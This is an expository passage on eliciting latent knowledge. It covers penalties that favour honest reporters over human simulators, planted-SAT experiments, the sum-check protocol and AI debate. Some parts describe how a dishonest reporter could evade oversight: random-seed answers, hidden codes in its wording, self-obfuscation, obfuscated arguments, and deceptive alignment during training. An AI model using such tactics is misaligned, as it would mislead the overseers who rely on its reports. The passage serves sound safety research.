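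Changing the training also helps. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80 percent accuracy on a reversal task for GLM and 0 percent for Llama, which has a different training objective. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on reversed text as well as ordinary text, and the models did far better on reversed questions. Training on reversed examples would presumably not help with factoring or the vault's cipher, so the reversal curse is a poor model of either, even though all three involve a question asked backwards.

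### Accurate orbits without Newton's forces

A network can make good forecasts without having found the variable a scientist would use to explain them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planets moving around suns. It forecast the planets' positions accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it a little further on examples of the gravitational force at points along the orbits. If its forecasts had relied on Newtonian mechanics, a few examples should have let it predict the force everywhere else.

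The model predicted forces poorly. The formulas that experimenters found to describe its predictions bore no resemblance to Newton's law and changed with the sample of solar systems. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the failure persisted in a model the size of GPT-2 trained on 20 billion tokens.

Computational hardness can't explain this, because a network that already has the positions could compute the force in a few steps. Suppose a planet is 3 units east and 4 units north of its sun, and the force at distance 1 is one unit. The planet's distance is 5, so the force on it is 1/25 of a unit, directed toward the sun. Its east and north components are −0.024 and −0.032.

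More likely, the transformer didn't need the force to forecast the orbits. The simulation leaves out the pull between planets, so every orbit is close to an ellipse, and a few numbers describing the ellipse are enough to continue it. Kepler forecast the positions of planets this way before Newton was born. A planet's own mass also has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so little can be inferred about the absolute size of the force from orbits alone. But orbits do show how the force weakens with distance, and the transformer's formulas got that wrong too.

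Vafa and colleagues used a more general version of this test on the board game Othello. They gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the models further on a small sample of labelled games. A model that relies on the board position should give the same label to two games that reach the same position by different moves. The models tended to treat different positions alike if they allowed the same legal next moves.

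This need not conflict with the finding that transformers keep posteriors apart even when these imply the same next token, because the two tests measure different things. A linear probe fitted to many exact answers shows whether the information is present in some accessible form. Further training on a few examples shows which information the network relies on by default. A distinction can be present in the activations and have little influence on what the network learns next. Training a reporter on a limited set of easy cases is much like the further training in the planet experiment, so developers who do this should take that experiment's negative result seriously, even where a probe could have found the right variable.

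### A test with planted problems

All the hidden problems in these experiments are small enough for a computer to solve almost instantly. The experiments can show that a network didn't do a small computation, but they can't show how the computation needed for an answer grows as inference gets harder. To measure that, an experimenter would have to vary the difficulty and keep everything else the same.

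The formulas from Cooper's proof would be suitable. The experimenter first picks a hidden assignment of true and false to the variables, then draws three-variable clauses that it satisfies, and so knows the answer without solving the formula. An existing solver can check that the clauses leave only one solution. A document lists the clauses and ends by describing a lamp that is green if x₁ is true and red if it is false. The formulas might have 20, 40, 80, 160 or 320 variables.

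One group of transformers would train on these documents. A second group would train on versions in which the lamp shows the result of a fresh coin flip, so solving the formula would not improve any forecast. Both groups would also train on some small formulas with complete solutions, because otherwise the coin-flip group might never learn what a solution is.

Planting an assignment creates a shortcut that the experimenter has to remove. A clause on three variables has eight versions, because each variable can appear with or without a "not", and the hidden assignment rules out one. In four of the remaining seven, a given variable appears in the form that is true under the hidden assignment, so counting how often x₁ appears with a "not" allows a better-than-chance guess at its value. The experimenter can prevent this by choosing clauses so that each variable appears equally often with and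 without a "not".

The experiment also needs a control set of formulas, in which every clause joins three consecutive variables in a row. These formulas would have the same length and look similar, but their treewidth is 2, so exact inference is fast. If a transformer fails on both sets, the cause may be the format or the length, and we could not yet attribute the failure to hard inference.

After training, the experimenter would freeze the transformers and train reporters with different amounts of computation. The smallest would be a linear map, and the largest could write thousands of tokens before answering. The experimenter would then measure the least computation needed to get, say, 95 percent of answers correct at each size. The same reporters would also be trained on the text alone. If they do just as well without the activations, they are solving the formulas without help from the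 predictor.

The reporters should answer questions about x₂ as well as x₁. A transformer that forecasts the lamp well has x₁ by construction, so reading x₁ off would prove little. The lamp never shows x₂. A transformer that solved the whole formula would also have x₂ available, but one that found a trick for x₁ might not. Christiano's proposed bound predicts low-compute answers about x₂ only if the transformer uses x₂ to forecast the lamp.

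In the coin-flip group, the necessary computation should grow with the formula, and faster for tangled clauses than for clauses in a row. It would be surprising if a small reporter succeeded there at every formula size, because the transformer would have done hard inference without any reward for it.

The range of sizes matters. Suppose one reporter's computation doubles with every 20 additional variables, which is exponential growth, and another's grows with the cube of the number of variables. Relative to what each needs for 20 variables, they would need:

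| Variables | Doubling every 20 variables | Cubic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 40 | 2 | 8 |
| 80 | 8 | 64 |
| 160 | 128 | 512 |
| 320 | 32,768 | 4,096 |

Up to 160 variables, the exponential reporter appears to need less compute than the cubic one. But each time the formula doubles in size, the exponential reporter's compute grows by a larger factor, while the cubic reporter's always grows by a factor of 8. This is a sign that the exponential reporter will eventually need more.

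A steep curve would not prove that the answers are infeasible to extract, since someone might train a better reporter. A flat curve would be more informative, because getting one requires a working reporter that answers with little compute at every size tested.

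## Using computation time to favour honest reporters

Hard inference can make an honest reporter slow, but a human simulator can be even slower because it has to do inference in a person's model of the world, while a direct translator can reuse inference the predictor has already done. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered training reporters to answer quickly as well as correctly.

### A penalty on running time

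Training adjusts a reporter to lower its *loss*, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. The proposal adds a term for the computation that the reporter uses:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{loss from wrong answers} + \lambda \times \text{steps}$$

The constant λ sets how much each step counts. Both reporters answer the easy training questions correctly, so training selects between them by the number of steps each takes.

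For a large enough predictor, that could be the wrong one. Christiano and colleagues mention a predictor with 10¹³ variables, where answering almost any question could mean looking at many of them. Suppose the translator looks at 1 percent of the variables and spends one step on each, or 10¹¹ steps in all. It loses to a simulator that needs 10⁹ steps and beats one that needs 10¹². The outcome for other predictors depends on whether the simulator's work stays fixed or grows too:

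| Variables in the predictor | Translator, 1% of variables | Simulator, fixed cost | Simulator, cost grows with the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 10⁸ | 10⁹ | 10⁹ |
| 10¹¹ | 10⁹ | 10⁹ | 10¹⁰ |
| 10¹³ | 10¹¹ | 10⁹ | 10¹² |
| 10¹⁵ | 10¹³ | 10⁹ | 10¹⁴ |

If the simulator's computation time is fixed, it takes less time than the translator for every predictor with more than 10¹¹ variables. In the last column, the translator always takes a tenth of the simulator's time.

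The simulator's computation time could grow because it need not copy a person's mediocre reasoning. The version that worries Christiano and colleagues does the best inference it can in the person's model. When inference is hard, more computation lets it answer more questions correctly, so a developer with bigger computers may end up with a simulator that uses more steps.

Christiano treated time differently from description length because the translator's possible saving in time has no fixed limit. A penalty on length also seems to favor the translator, because the simulator has to contain a description of the person's whole model. But the translator can save at most the length of that description. If the person's model takes 10⁹ parameters to describe, a translator that needs 10¹⁰ is still longer than the simulator. The possible saving in time is all the computation that the simulator spends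 on inference, which can grow much faster than the description. Adding 20 yes-or-no variables to the person's model adds only 20 probability tables to its description but multiplies the number of possible worlds by about a million.

### Training questions that slow the simulator down

The time penalty can fail because inference in the person's model may not be very hard on the training questions. If exact inference is feasible there, the simulator needs a fixed amount of computation, and the translator becomes slower than the simulator once the predictor is large enough. Problems such as encrypted messages make exact inference infeasible in general, but Christiano and colleagues note that the simulator may not have to solve them to get a perfect score in training. The translator may also fail on encrypted messages.

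The number of hard questions needed in training depends on λ. Suppose a wrong answer adds 1 to the loss and each step adds 10⁻¹². With 10¹³ variables, a translator that is always right has an average loss of 0.1, and a simulator that spends 10¹² steps on each question has a loss of 1. A lazy simulator could stop after 10⁹ steps and get a fraction *e* of the questions wrong, for a loss of *e* + 0.001. The translator has a lower loss than the lazy simulator only if *e* is above 0.099, or about a tenth of the training questions.

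If each step adds only 10⁻¹⁴ to the loss, failing on one question in a thousand is enough. But the translator's lead over the thorough simulator shrinks from 0.9 to 0.009. The simulator reproduces people's mistakes, so it would have the lower loss if 1 percent of the training labels contained such mistakes. With a weak penalty, the training set therefore needs fewer hard questions but more accurate labels.

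Labelling is also difficult, because the labeller has to know answers that are hard to get from the footage. One way around this is to have the person who plans the tampering write the labels. Christiano and colleagues describe a trusted operator who thinks of three weaknesses in the camera's software, out of perhaps a hundred, and exploits one. An observer who thinks of three others sees nothing wrong. To match the operator's labels, a simulator has to check all hundred, which is still quick. If the tampering used six weaknesses at once and left recognisable signs only in that combination, the simulator would have about 1.2 billion combinations to check. The operator would not need to search, because they chose the combination themselves.

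This would help only if the predictor had worked out which weaknesses the plan exploits and the simulator could not do so as quickly. If the simulator can trace the actions forwards through the software, it does not need to search. If operators have favorites, it can check those first and accept a few errors. Christiano and colleagues therefore require direct translation to be an efficient way to save time, compared with any other way of speeding up the simulator.

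Still, Christiano and colleagues find that this counterexample "offers much more hope" than their earlier ones. A penalty on length stops favouring the translator once the predictor is large enough, whatever the training questions are, but whether a penalty on time favours it depends on the questions, which developers can choose. They did not have a dataset that would give the translator a large enough advantage, but they could not rule out that a clever one would.

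### Comparing answers across cases

Developers can also make the simulator's task harder by checking its answers against each other. In an example from the ELK report, the predictor gives tampering a probability of 49 percent because it understands the effect of an innocent-looking feature of the plan. A person who notices the feature would say 1 percent. Both put the chance that the vault stops the thief at 1 percent. The predictor therefore expects a diamond on the screen about half the time, while the person expects one about 2 percent of the time.

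Across many such plans, a diamond is visible half the time, and the simulator explains it as a person would, treating tampering and a successful defence as equally likely. It reports each in about 25 percent of cases but almost never both. If they were independent, both would occur in about 6 percent of cases. The translator reports tampering in 49 percent of cases and a successful defence in 1 percent, with no strange tendency for one to exclude the other. A person could notice the simulator's pattern and penalise it without knowing which plans involved tampering.

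A simulator could adjust its answers to hide the pattern, but it would first have to find where the person's expectations are wrong. Running the full predictor on many plans would reveal this but take a great deal of computation. A much smaller model might be enough, which would weaken the proposal. If the person's model has size *N* and the predictor has size 10¹²*N*, a model of size 2*N* could reveal many of the same errors, and running it many times would still take far less computation than translating. Christiano and colleagues say this argument is far from conclusive and think some other consistency check might give the translator a large advantage.

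### A penalty on late-computed variables

The translator and the simulator also need different parts of the predictor's computation. The simulator needs the forecast footage, which the predictor computes last, while the translator needs only the variables that describe the diamond, which the predictor computes earlier.

Suppose the predictor works through events in order. A thief takes the diamond at minute 10 and leaves a fake screen in front of the camera, and at minute 60 the screen tears. The translator can report the theft once the predictor has reached minute 10. The simulator has to wait until minute 60 to find out whether a person would notice. Christiano and colleagues propose penalising the reporter for all the computation used to produce the variables it reads. They also penalise it for its own computation, because otherwise it could read only the predictor's inputs and redo the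 rest of the predictor's computation without penalty.

This penalty fails when a reporter can tell what people will believe before it can tell what is true. Suppose a competent thief tampers with the camera at minute 5, so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. At minute 5 it isn't yet clear whether there will be a theft, but it is clear that nobody will believe there was one. A reporter can therefore stop as soon as it finds a good argument either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. On training questions that people answer correctly, the diamond is safe exactly when people think it is, so stopping at the first argument saves computation without changing the answer. In the thief example, this reporter says that the diamond is safe.

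However, this reporter partly relies on facts about the diamond itself, so it must contain something like a direct translator. Christiano and colleagues think that finding any training task for which translation is useful may be the hardest part of ELK, even if the reporter that training selects also uses dishonest shortcuts. Developers might then extract the translator with *imitative generalization*, in which training searches for information that helps people, assisted by AI, do the task themselves. People would use both the translator and the shortcuts to score well, then drop the shortcuts when they wanted true answers. Christiano and colleagues think there is a less than 50% chance that the penalties can be improved enough for this to work.

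Entrants to a contest the Alignment Research Center ran in early 2022 proposed other ways to restrict what the reporter reads. According to the center's *ELK prize results*, letting a reporter choose its own small set of variables leads to nearly the same counterexample as before. Fixing the set in advance may leave an honest reporter with nothing useful to read. For example, a predictor could keep a list of facts in some internal language and store the fact about the diamond in a different place each time.

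### Reporters that use the predictor as a random seed

Another group of entrants wanted to reward reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening. When a real diamond and a hacked camera produce identical footage, only a translator's answers differ between the two cases. A developer could therefore favour reporters whose answers are hard to predict from the footage, or whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes.

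A bad reporter can pass this test by treating the internal state as a *random seed*, a number that selects one outcome of a random draw. It works out which worlds a person would consider possible given the footage, then uses the seed to pick one. In the three-variable vault, it would report a theft in about 1 in 199 of the cases where the diamond is visible, but those would not be the cases where a theft happened.

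Using the seed adds hardly any computation to simulating the person. So if the simulator is much simpler and faster than the translator, the random-seed reporter is too. Rewarding variation therefore doesn't remove the need for a computational advantage.

Contestants then suggested rewarding information that is *useful* to a second AI, such as one that has to guess the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers. Hard inference helps the honest reporter in a new way here. The random-seed reporter's answers may contain plenty of information about that state, but recovering it may take too much computation for the second AI, whereas a translator's answers would be easier to use.

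A bad reporter can defeat this proposal only by hiding information in a form that is easy to decode. It could encode the information in its choice of wording, or in its answers to questions that the person is unsure about. Developers can make such codes much harder to construct by standardising the wording and checking that the answers are consistent. The Alignment Research Center says that a code that survives both measures may not be computationally feasible in every case, but it can imagine cases where one is. This counterexample needs an additional pessimistic assumption, so proposals that it alone defeated won prizes, while proposals that the plain random-seed reporter defeated received honorable mentions.

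Computational hardness can also help a bad reporter avoid detection. Some entrants proposed detecting a simulator by checking whether other programs could reuse its parts to predict human behavior. A simulator would pass this check if it were *obfuscated*, meaning rewritten so that it does the same thing but is infeasible to take apart. It could still be much faster than a translator.

### Counting logic gates

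A strong penalty on running time can also favour a reporter that has memorised every training answer, because looking up an answer in a table may be faster than working it out. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who is generally sceptical of speed penalties, raised this problem. One response is to penalise the number of logic gates the reporter needs when it is written as a Boolean circuit. A large table needs many gates, so this penalty covers stored answers as well as computation.

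Hubinger and Kate Woolverton's *circuit distillation prior* builds on this measure. It also gives the reporter credit for depending on the details of the predictor. A translator works only if the predictor stores its facts in the right places, while a simulator depends at most on the predictor's model of people. The credit is the size of the smallest predictor with which the reporter would still answer the training questions correctly.

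Let *T* be the translator's size in gates, *S* the simulator's, *M* the whole predictor's and *H* that of the predictor's model of people. The translator gets a credit of *M* and the simulator a credit of *H*, so the translator wins if

$$T - M < S - H \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad T < S + (M - H)$$

A plain penalty on circuit size would favour the translator only if it were smaller than the simulator. If the predictor has 10¹³ gates and 10¹² of them model people, the translator can now have up to 9 × 10¹² more gates than the simulator and still be favoured.

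A simulator might get a larger credit by checking that the predictor is the one it expects and answering nonsense otherwise. Christiano and colleagues had found that this trick defeats a similar proposal of theirs. Under the new measure, comparing gates one by one gives no net gain, because each comparison raises the credit by one gate but adds at least one gate to the simulator.

A more efficient check might still work. If a few tests of the predictor's results could determine all its gates, the simulator would get nearly the full credit with only a small increase in size. The translator's extra allowance would then shrink from *M* − *H* to the size of the check. Hubinger and Woolverton argue that such a check would have to meet very strict conditions, but they can't rule it out. The allowance is also of little use if the predictor is very small compared with the translator.

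Their proposal keeps the earlier requirement that the translator be small enough to win. They share ARC's hope that the simulator will need a lot of computation to do well in training, but Hubinger describes that argument as very fragile. They also leave open how to implement the measure for a trained network. Calculating the penalty may be much harder than counting steps, because it requires searching for the smallest predictor that works with a given reporter.

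### Later work on the same idea

Much of the later discussion of speed penalties concerns *deceptive alignment*, in which a model with unintended goals behaves well during training so that it will be deployed. The hope is that a model with only just enough computation for its task will have none left to plan a deception. The review *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* describes several ways to apply such a penalty, including rewarding a network for producing its answer at an early layer and training larger and larger models until one performs well enough. According to the review, these methods are generally uncompetitive in performance, and many of the arguments lack formal proofs.

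The review also covers an objection to penalising computation time. With enough different tasks, the fastest solution may be a program that searches for other programs, and the fastest search may stop at the simplest program that works. The time penalty would then favour simplicity, which would favour the simulator over the translator when the predictor is large, because the simulator has the shorter description.

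More recent work tries to get honest answers by changing the feedback. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define ELK formally, using diagrams of how a model's training environment relates to its beliefs. They show that, in certain circumstances, correct feedback during training gives a model an incentive to answer honestly. By planning the tampering and then labelling it, an operator could give correct feedback on some questions that observers would get wrong, but only for tampering that people can devise.

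*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes an approach in which developers tell a language model during training how good each evaluator is, then ask it in deployment to answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. The Alignment Research Center had considered similar proposals in the contest and thought that a model might learn to simulate better and better evaluators without reporting what it knows. If simulating even a very good evaluator takes less computation than translating, the training does not favor the translator.

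## Answers that are costly to find but cheap to check

A time penalty is meant to train a reporter that the owner can trust. The owner could also demand proof of each answer. Checking a proof can take far less computation than finding the answer, so an owner with a small computer might still be able to check a very large predictor's answers.

### Certificates

When the answer to an NP question is "yes", there is evidence for it that can be checked quickly, called a *certificate*. Suppose a predictor has somehow factored the 617-digit number on the vault's screen. The reporter can give the owner the two primes, and the owner can multiply them and compare the product with the number. If the reporter says that an encrypted message orders a theft, it can provide the message and the key. The owner can encrypt the message again and compare the result with the letters on the thief's phone. Either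 check takes a fraction of a second and rejects a false certificate, however convincing it looks.

Proving that a formula has no satisfying assignment is harder than proving that it has one. For a formula with 100 variables, the obvious proof is a list of 2¹⁰⁰ failed assignments, and complexity theorists doubt that every unsatisfiable formula has a short proof. According to MIT's lecture notes *The sum-check protocol*, they also doubt that every long computation has a proof much shorter than the computation itself. An exact count of solutions is hard to prove for a similar reason. Four satisfying assignments prove that a formula has at least four solutions, but not that it has no others.

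### Checking a count without counting

In an *interactive proof*, a verifier asks a prover random questions and accepts a small chance of error. *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, 1992) shows how a prover can use the *sum-check protocol* to convince a verifier of the number of solutions to a formula, even though the verifier could never count them. The survey *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* ranks this result among the most celebrated in complexity theory.

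The protocol needs a polynomial that equals 1 when an assignment satisfies the formula and 0 when it does not. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. Then "not *a*" becomes 1 − *a*, "*a* and *b*" becomes *ab*, and "*a* or *b*" becomes *a* + *b* − *ab*. The small formula from the hardness proof, (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃), turns into

$$g(x_1,x_2,x_3) = (x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2)(1 - x_1 + x_1x_3)$$

Adding up *g* over the eight assignments gives the number of solutions, 4. But *g* also has values at inputs that aren't truth values, such as x₁ = 3, and the protocol depends on those values.

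The prover claims that the sum is 4. It leaves x₁ open, sums *g* over both values of x₂ and x₃, and sends the result, (X + 1)(2 − X). The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1 add up to 4. This shows only that the message agrees with the claim, and a liar could arrange that too. So the verifier picks a random number, say 3. The message gives −4 there, and the prover now has to show that −4 really is the sum of *g* over x₂ and x₃ when x₁ is 3. They then repeat the procedure for the other variables:

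| Open variable | Prover's message | Value at 0 plus value at 1 | Random challenge | Value to prove next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (X + 1)(2 − X) | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 | −4 |
| x₂ | 2X − 3 | −3 − 1 = −4 | 5 | 7 |
| x₃ | 14 − 21X | 14 − 7 = 7 | 2 | −28 |

No variables remain, so the verifier puts the three challenges into *g*:

$$g(3,5,2) = (3 + 5 - 15)(1 - 3 + 6) = -7 \times 4 = -28$$

The values match, so the verifier accepts. As a16z crypto's *The Sum-check Protocol* explains, the verifier has replaced a sum over all inputs with a single evaluation at a random point.

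Both sides do this arithmetic modulo a prime, which keeps the numbers small and lets the verifier draw challenges from a finite set. Modulo 101, for example, −28 becomes 73.

Suppose the prover instead claims that there are 5 solutions. The correct first message has values at 0 and 1 that add up to 4, so the prover must send a different polynomial, such as 2 + 2X − X², whose values there are 2 and 3. At the challenge 3, this polynomial gives −1 instead of −4, so the prover must defend another false sum. It can then send 5X − 3 and 14 − 6X, which both pass the addition check. But the last message gives 2 at the final challenge, where the verifier computes −28, so the verifier rejects the claim.

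The prover can cheat undetected only if, at some challenge, a false polynomial it sent has the same value as the correct one. Modulo 101, two different quadratics agree at no more than 2 of the 101 possible challenges, and two different straight lines agree at no more than one. Over the three rounds, the chance of cheating undetected is therefore at most (2 + 1 + 1)/101, or about 4 percent. The prover must send each polynomial before it learns the challenge, because otherwise it could choose a false one that has the correct value at that point.

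A larger prime reduces the chance that a false count goes undetected. For a formula with 100 variables and 400 three-variable clauses, the prime should exceed 2¹⁰⁰, because the protocol establishes the count only up to multiples of the prime. The chance of missing a false count is then at most 1,200/2¹⁰⁰, less than one in 10²⁷. The verifier reads about 1,300 coefficients and evaluates the polynomial once. A posterior probability is a ratio of two counts, so the owner would run the protocol twice to check it.

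The protocol takes one round per variable, and complexity theorists don't expect a fixed number of rounds to be enough. Wu explains in *The sum-check protocol* that one round can prove anything a fixed number of rounds can, and that if one-round proofs existed for every unsatisfiable formula, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

### What the prover needs and what the proof leaves open

The protocol does not reduce the prover's work. With 100 variables, the obvious way to compute the first message is to add up 2⁹⁹ terms for each of several values of X. A prover that knew only the count would still have to compute other sums, such as those with x₁ equal to 3. The protocol therefore helps only if the predictor has or can compute both the answer and the numbers that the proof requires. If nobody has broken the thief's cipher, there is no certificate to provide. An amortised network trained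 on millions of sampled worlds may be right when it returns a theft probability of 0.9, but it cannot supply a proof.

The question must also be formal, because the verifier has to evaluate *g*. Suppose the reporter identifies variable 7,214 in the predictor's network as standing for the diamond being on its pedestal, and proves that the variable has probability 0.9 of being true. The owner learns what the network implies about variable 7,214, but not whether that variable has anything to do with the diamond. A human simulator could instead pick the variable for what a person would believe and give an equally valid proof. Interactive proofs can therefore reduce the owner's computation, but they don't help the owner choose between the translator and the simulator.

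A person's judgement can't simply replace the formula. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) warn in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the main theorems about interactive proofs are false when a computation can consult a *black box*, something that answers questions but whose inner workings nobody can inspect. The sum-check protocol, for example, fails because it has to evaluate the formula at values such as x₁ = 3, and a person can only judge scenes in which x₁ is true or false.

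### Debate and obfuscated arguments

A second prover can make up for the missing formula. In *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems defend opposite answers before a human judge. One splits its claim into smaller claims, the other picks one of these to attack, and they continue until the remaining claim is simple enough to judge. The judge follows only one path through a tree of claims that may be enormous. If the debaters have unlimited computation and play optimally, a polynomial-time judge can settle every problem in *PSPACE*, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. This class includes deciding whether a claimed count is right, and the result still holds when human judgement is a black box.

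Real debaters have limited computation. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported a problem they named *obfuscated arguments*, which arose in debates between people about physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a false answer, and neither side could find the faulty step.

For example, suppose two debaters argue over whether the 617-digit number is prime. Both can run a fast primality test and see that it is composite. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no divisor in the lower half of the range up to its square root and none in the upper half. One of these claims is false, but reliably telling which one would require the ability to factor the number, so the honest debater has to guess. The dishonest debater then splits the chosen half and makes the same argument about the two parts. Narrowing the range to a single candidate takes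 about 1,024 rounds, and the chance of guessing right every time is roughly 1 in 10³⁰⁸.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect this particular trick to defeat debate, since the honest side can present the primality test and a proof that it works. The physics arguments worried them more because those arguments looked like honest ones. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong. A judge who checks ten steps at random finds the mistake 1 percent of the time. If the argument is sound, a dishonest opponent can still claim that it contains a mistake, and ten checks will usually not show the judge whether it does. A faulty step is a certificate against the argument, and like other certificates it may be easy to check but infeasible to find. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust only arguments that are short enough, or robust enough, for random checking to expose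 a false conclusion.

### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation by requiring one debater to write down every step of the computation that leads to its answer. The other debater names a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved in 2023 that for a computation of *T* steps, an honest debater needs time of order *T* log *T*, and the judge needs a fixed number of human judgements however large *T* is. The honest debater wins even if its opponent has unlimited computation, because it can find an error by redoing each step. For an NP question, the first debater writes down a certificate and then the steps of checking it.

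Human judgements vary, so another version of the protocol works with probabilities. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a procedure in which one debater states the probability of the next result at each step, and the other either accepts it or stops the debate to dispute it. The judge then estimates the disputed probability by collecting human answers. The final result must not be too sensitive to these probabilities. If a shift of one percentage point in the human answers can change the probability of the final result by at most *K* points, the number of answers needed grows with *K*².

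With the constants in the published protocol, *K* = 1 still requires about 20 million human answers to the disputed question. Those constants come from a proof, and a practical version could presumably use far fewer answers.

A bigger limitation is the need for a complete written argument that a person could check step by step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how to handle computations that have no such argument of manageable length. A predictor that recognises tampering from patterns in millions of videos might be right but unable to produce such an argument.

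### Paying the prover for finding errors in probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to splitting claims but gives the two sides different jobs. A *prover* states an answer, and an *estimator* gives a probability for it. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims. The estimator then gives probabilities for the subclaims, which imply a new probability for the original claim. The prover wins points if the new probability differs from the old one in the direction the prover named. The prover then chooses one subclaim, and the procedure repeats until a human judges the last claim. Each round counts for more than the one before, so an honest prover can recover its earlier losses when the estimator's errors are eventually exposed.

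The estimator never has to find the faulty step. Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims that must all hold, exactly one of them is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a probability of 90 percent. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 10 points. If the prover does this again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point, which leaves the prover almost nothing to gain. But the estimator must give a joint distribution over the subclaims, so that it can account for exactly one being false and the argument therefore failing. Ten independent probabilities of 90 percent would instead imply a 35 percent chance that the argument holds.

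The theorem assumes that a single available strategy for the prover answers every question in the tree correctly. It also assumes *ρ-stability*: if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion drawn from them is wrong with probability at most ρε. How demanding this is depends on the type of argument:

| Argument | Smallest ρ |
|---|---|
| Most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do | 4 |
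| Most studies support a drug, and 50 out of 99 do | 50 |
| All of *q* steps must be right | *q* |

With *d* levels of subclaims, an honest prover that meets these conditions can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever the estimator does. If a prover answers only a fraction of questions correctly, some estimator of limited size can hold its average payoff to that fraction of 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, plus a small error. So if the prover plays nearly optimally against an estimator that responds nearly optimally, the prover is right on all but a small fraction of questions. If stability fails, an honest prover may lose, but some estimator can still limit a dishonest prover's average payoff. An earlier version of the proof defined stability incorrectly. Chen, Li and Xun found the error and joined the paper, and the July 2026 revision corrects it.

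If the tree has ten levels and each claim splits into five true subclaims, any three of which are enough to support it, then ρ is 5/3. Training would get a usable signal after roughly 165 debates, although the tree has almost 10 million endpoints. But to keep the prover's error rate below 50 percent, the upper bound on the estimator's size is more than 10¹⁴ operations for every bit in the question, ignoring a constant factor. A much smaller estimator might be enough.

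The proof also constructs the estimator with a procedure that needs the correct answers, which would take exponential computation to obtain. It shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training would find it. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried such training with two copies of a one-billion-parameter language model, on questions about long reading passages. They trained the estimator on the correct answers to subclaims in every round, and the prover by reinforcement learning in every fifth round. They report that the debates consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning, and that the models instead exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play.

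Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn. They argue that the models' size isn't the whole explanation, but an experiment with models this small can't establish that. Before training, the estimator sometimes failed to output a valid probability. The reading questions were meant to be easy for people, so the experiment doesn't test hard inference or deliberately obfuscated arguments.

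Barnes objected to the protocol on different grounds, in the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). She was impressed by the formal work but didn't think it solved the original examples. She argued that a judge can always avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part is still accepting honest arguments of the same kind, and the stability condition excludes many of them. She also noted that even a better protocol would not fully solve ELK, because a model may know things that it can't support with an argument people can follow.

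### How sensitive an argument may be

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the estimator's probabilities with a simpler rule. After the first debater splits a claim into subclaims, the second either wins by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors or picks a subclaim to continue with. Suppose the first debater says that two thirds of the papers in a field support a claim, but fewer than half do. At least a sixth of all the papers must then be misreported as supporting it, so a paper drawn at random from the supposed supporters is misreported with probability at least (1/6)/(2/3), or 1/4.

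The second debater can therefore catch the lie without any idea where it is. With three levels of this kind, a single debate catches the lie with probability at least 1/64, and running about 290 debates catches it with 99 percent probability. If each level had 99 papers, checking everything would mean judging about 970,000 claims. Unlike the theorem for prover-estimator debate, this result holds for each individual question, and neither side has to adapt its strategy to the other's.

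Li and colleagues also proved that if a protocol treats human judgement as a black box, the number of judgements it needs to find a flaw grows at least in proportion to ρᵈ. In the argument about the 617-digit number, ρ is 2 and *d* is about 1,024, so the judge would do no better than trying every divisor. A count of satisfying assignments is just as sensitive to a single error, yet the sum-check protocol verifies it in one round per variable. It can do this because the verifier has the formula and can evaluate it at values other than true and false.

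A robust argument may not need a second debater. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) criticise debate for assuming that both systems are equally capable and that one of them is truthful. Their single-prover protocols cover computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers change. If a false result requires at least 1 percent of the answers to be wrong, 300 random checks find a wrong one with 95 percent probability. Most of their work goes into ensuring that the prover asked the right questions, since each may depend on earlier answers. Another of their protocols needs only one query, but the black box it queries must behave like a low-degree polynomial. One can put a database into that form, but there is no obvious way to do so with a person's judgement.

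Chen and colleagues suggest making human answers more robust by rephrasing the question or by taking the majority answer from several people. This works when people make different mistakes. It would not help the owner of the SmartVault, because everyone who watches the same doctored footage will report that the diamond is there.

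## The cost of finding a reporter or an explanation

A reporter that answers quickly can still be infeasible to find. Suppose the predictor encrypts its record of whether the diamond is real, and decrypting it takes a 128-bit key. A reporter with the key built in would need only a few thousand operations per answer, but a developer searching for the key would face 2¹²⁸ candidates. Labelled examples would let the developer reject wrong keys. But if the cipher is good, an almost correct key does no better than a random one, so training could not find the right key through gradual improvement.

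The example leaves out that a predictor has to unscramble the fact to use it in its forecasts, so the key must be somewhere in the predictor's computation, where a reporter might find it. The difficulty of finding the reporter therefore depends on how much a developer can learn from the predictor's internals.

### Training that ignores the predictor

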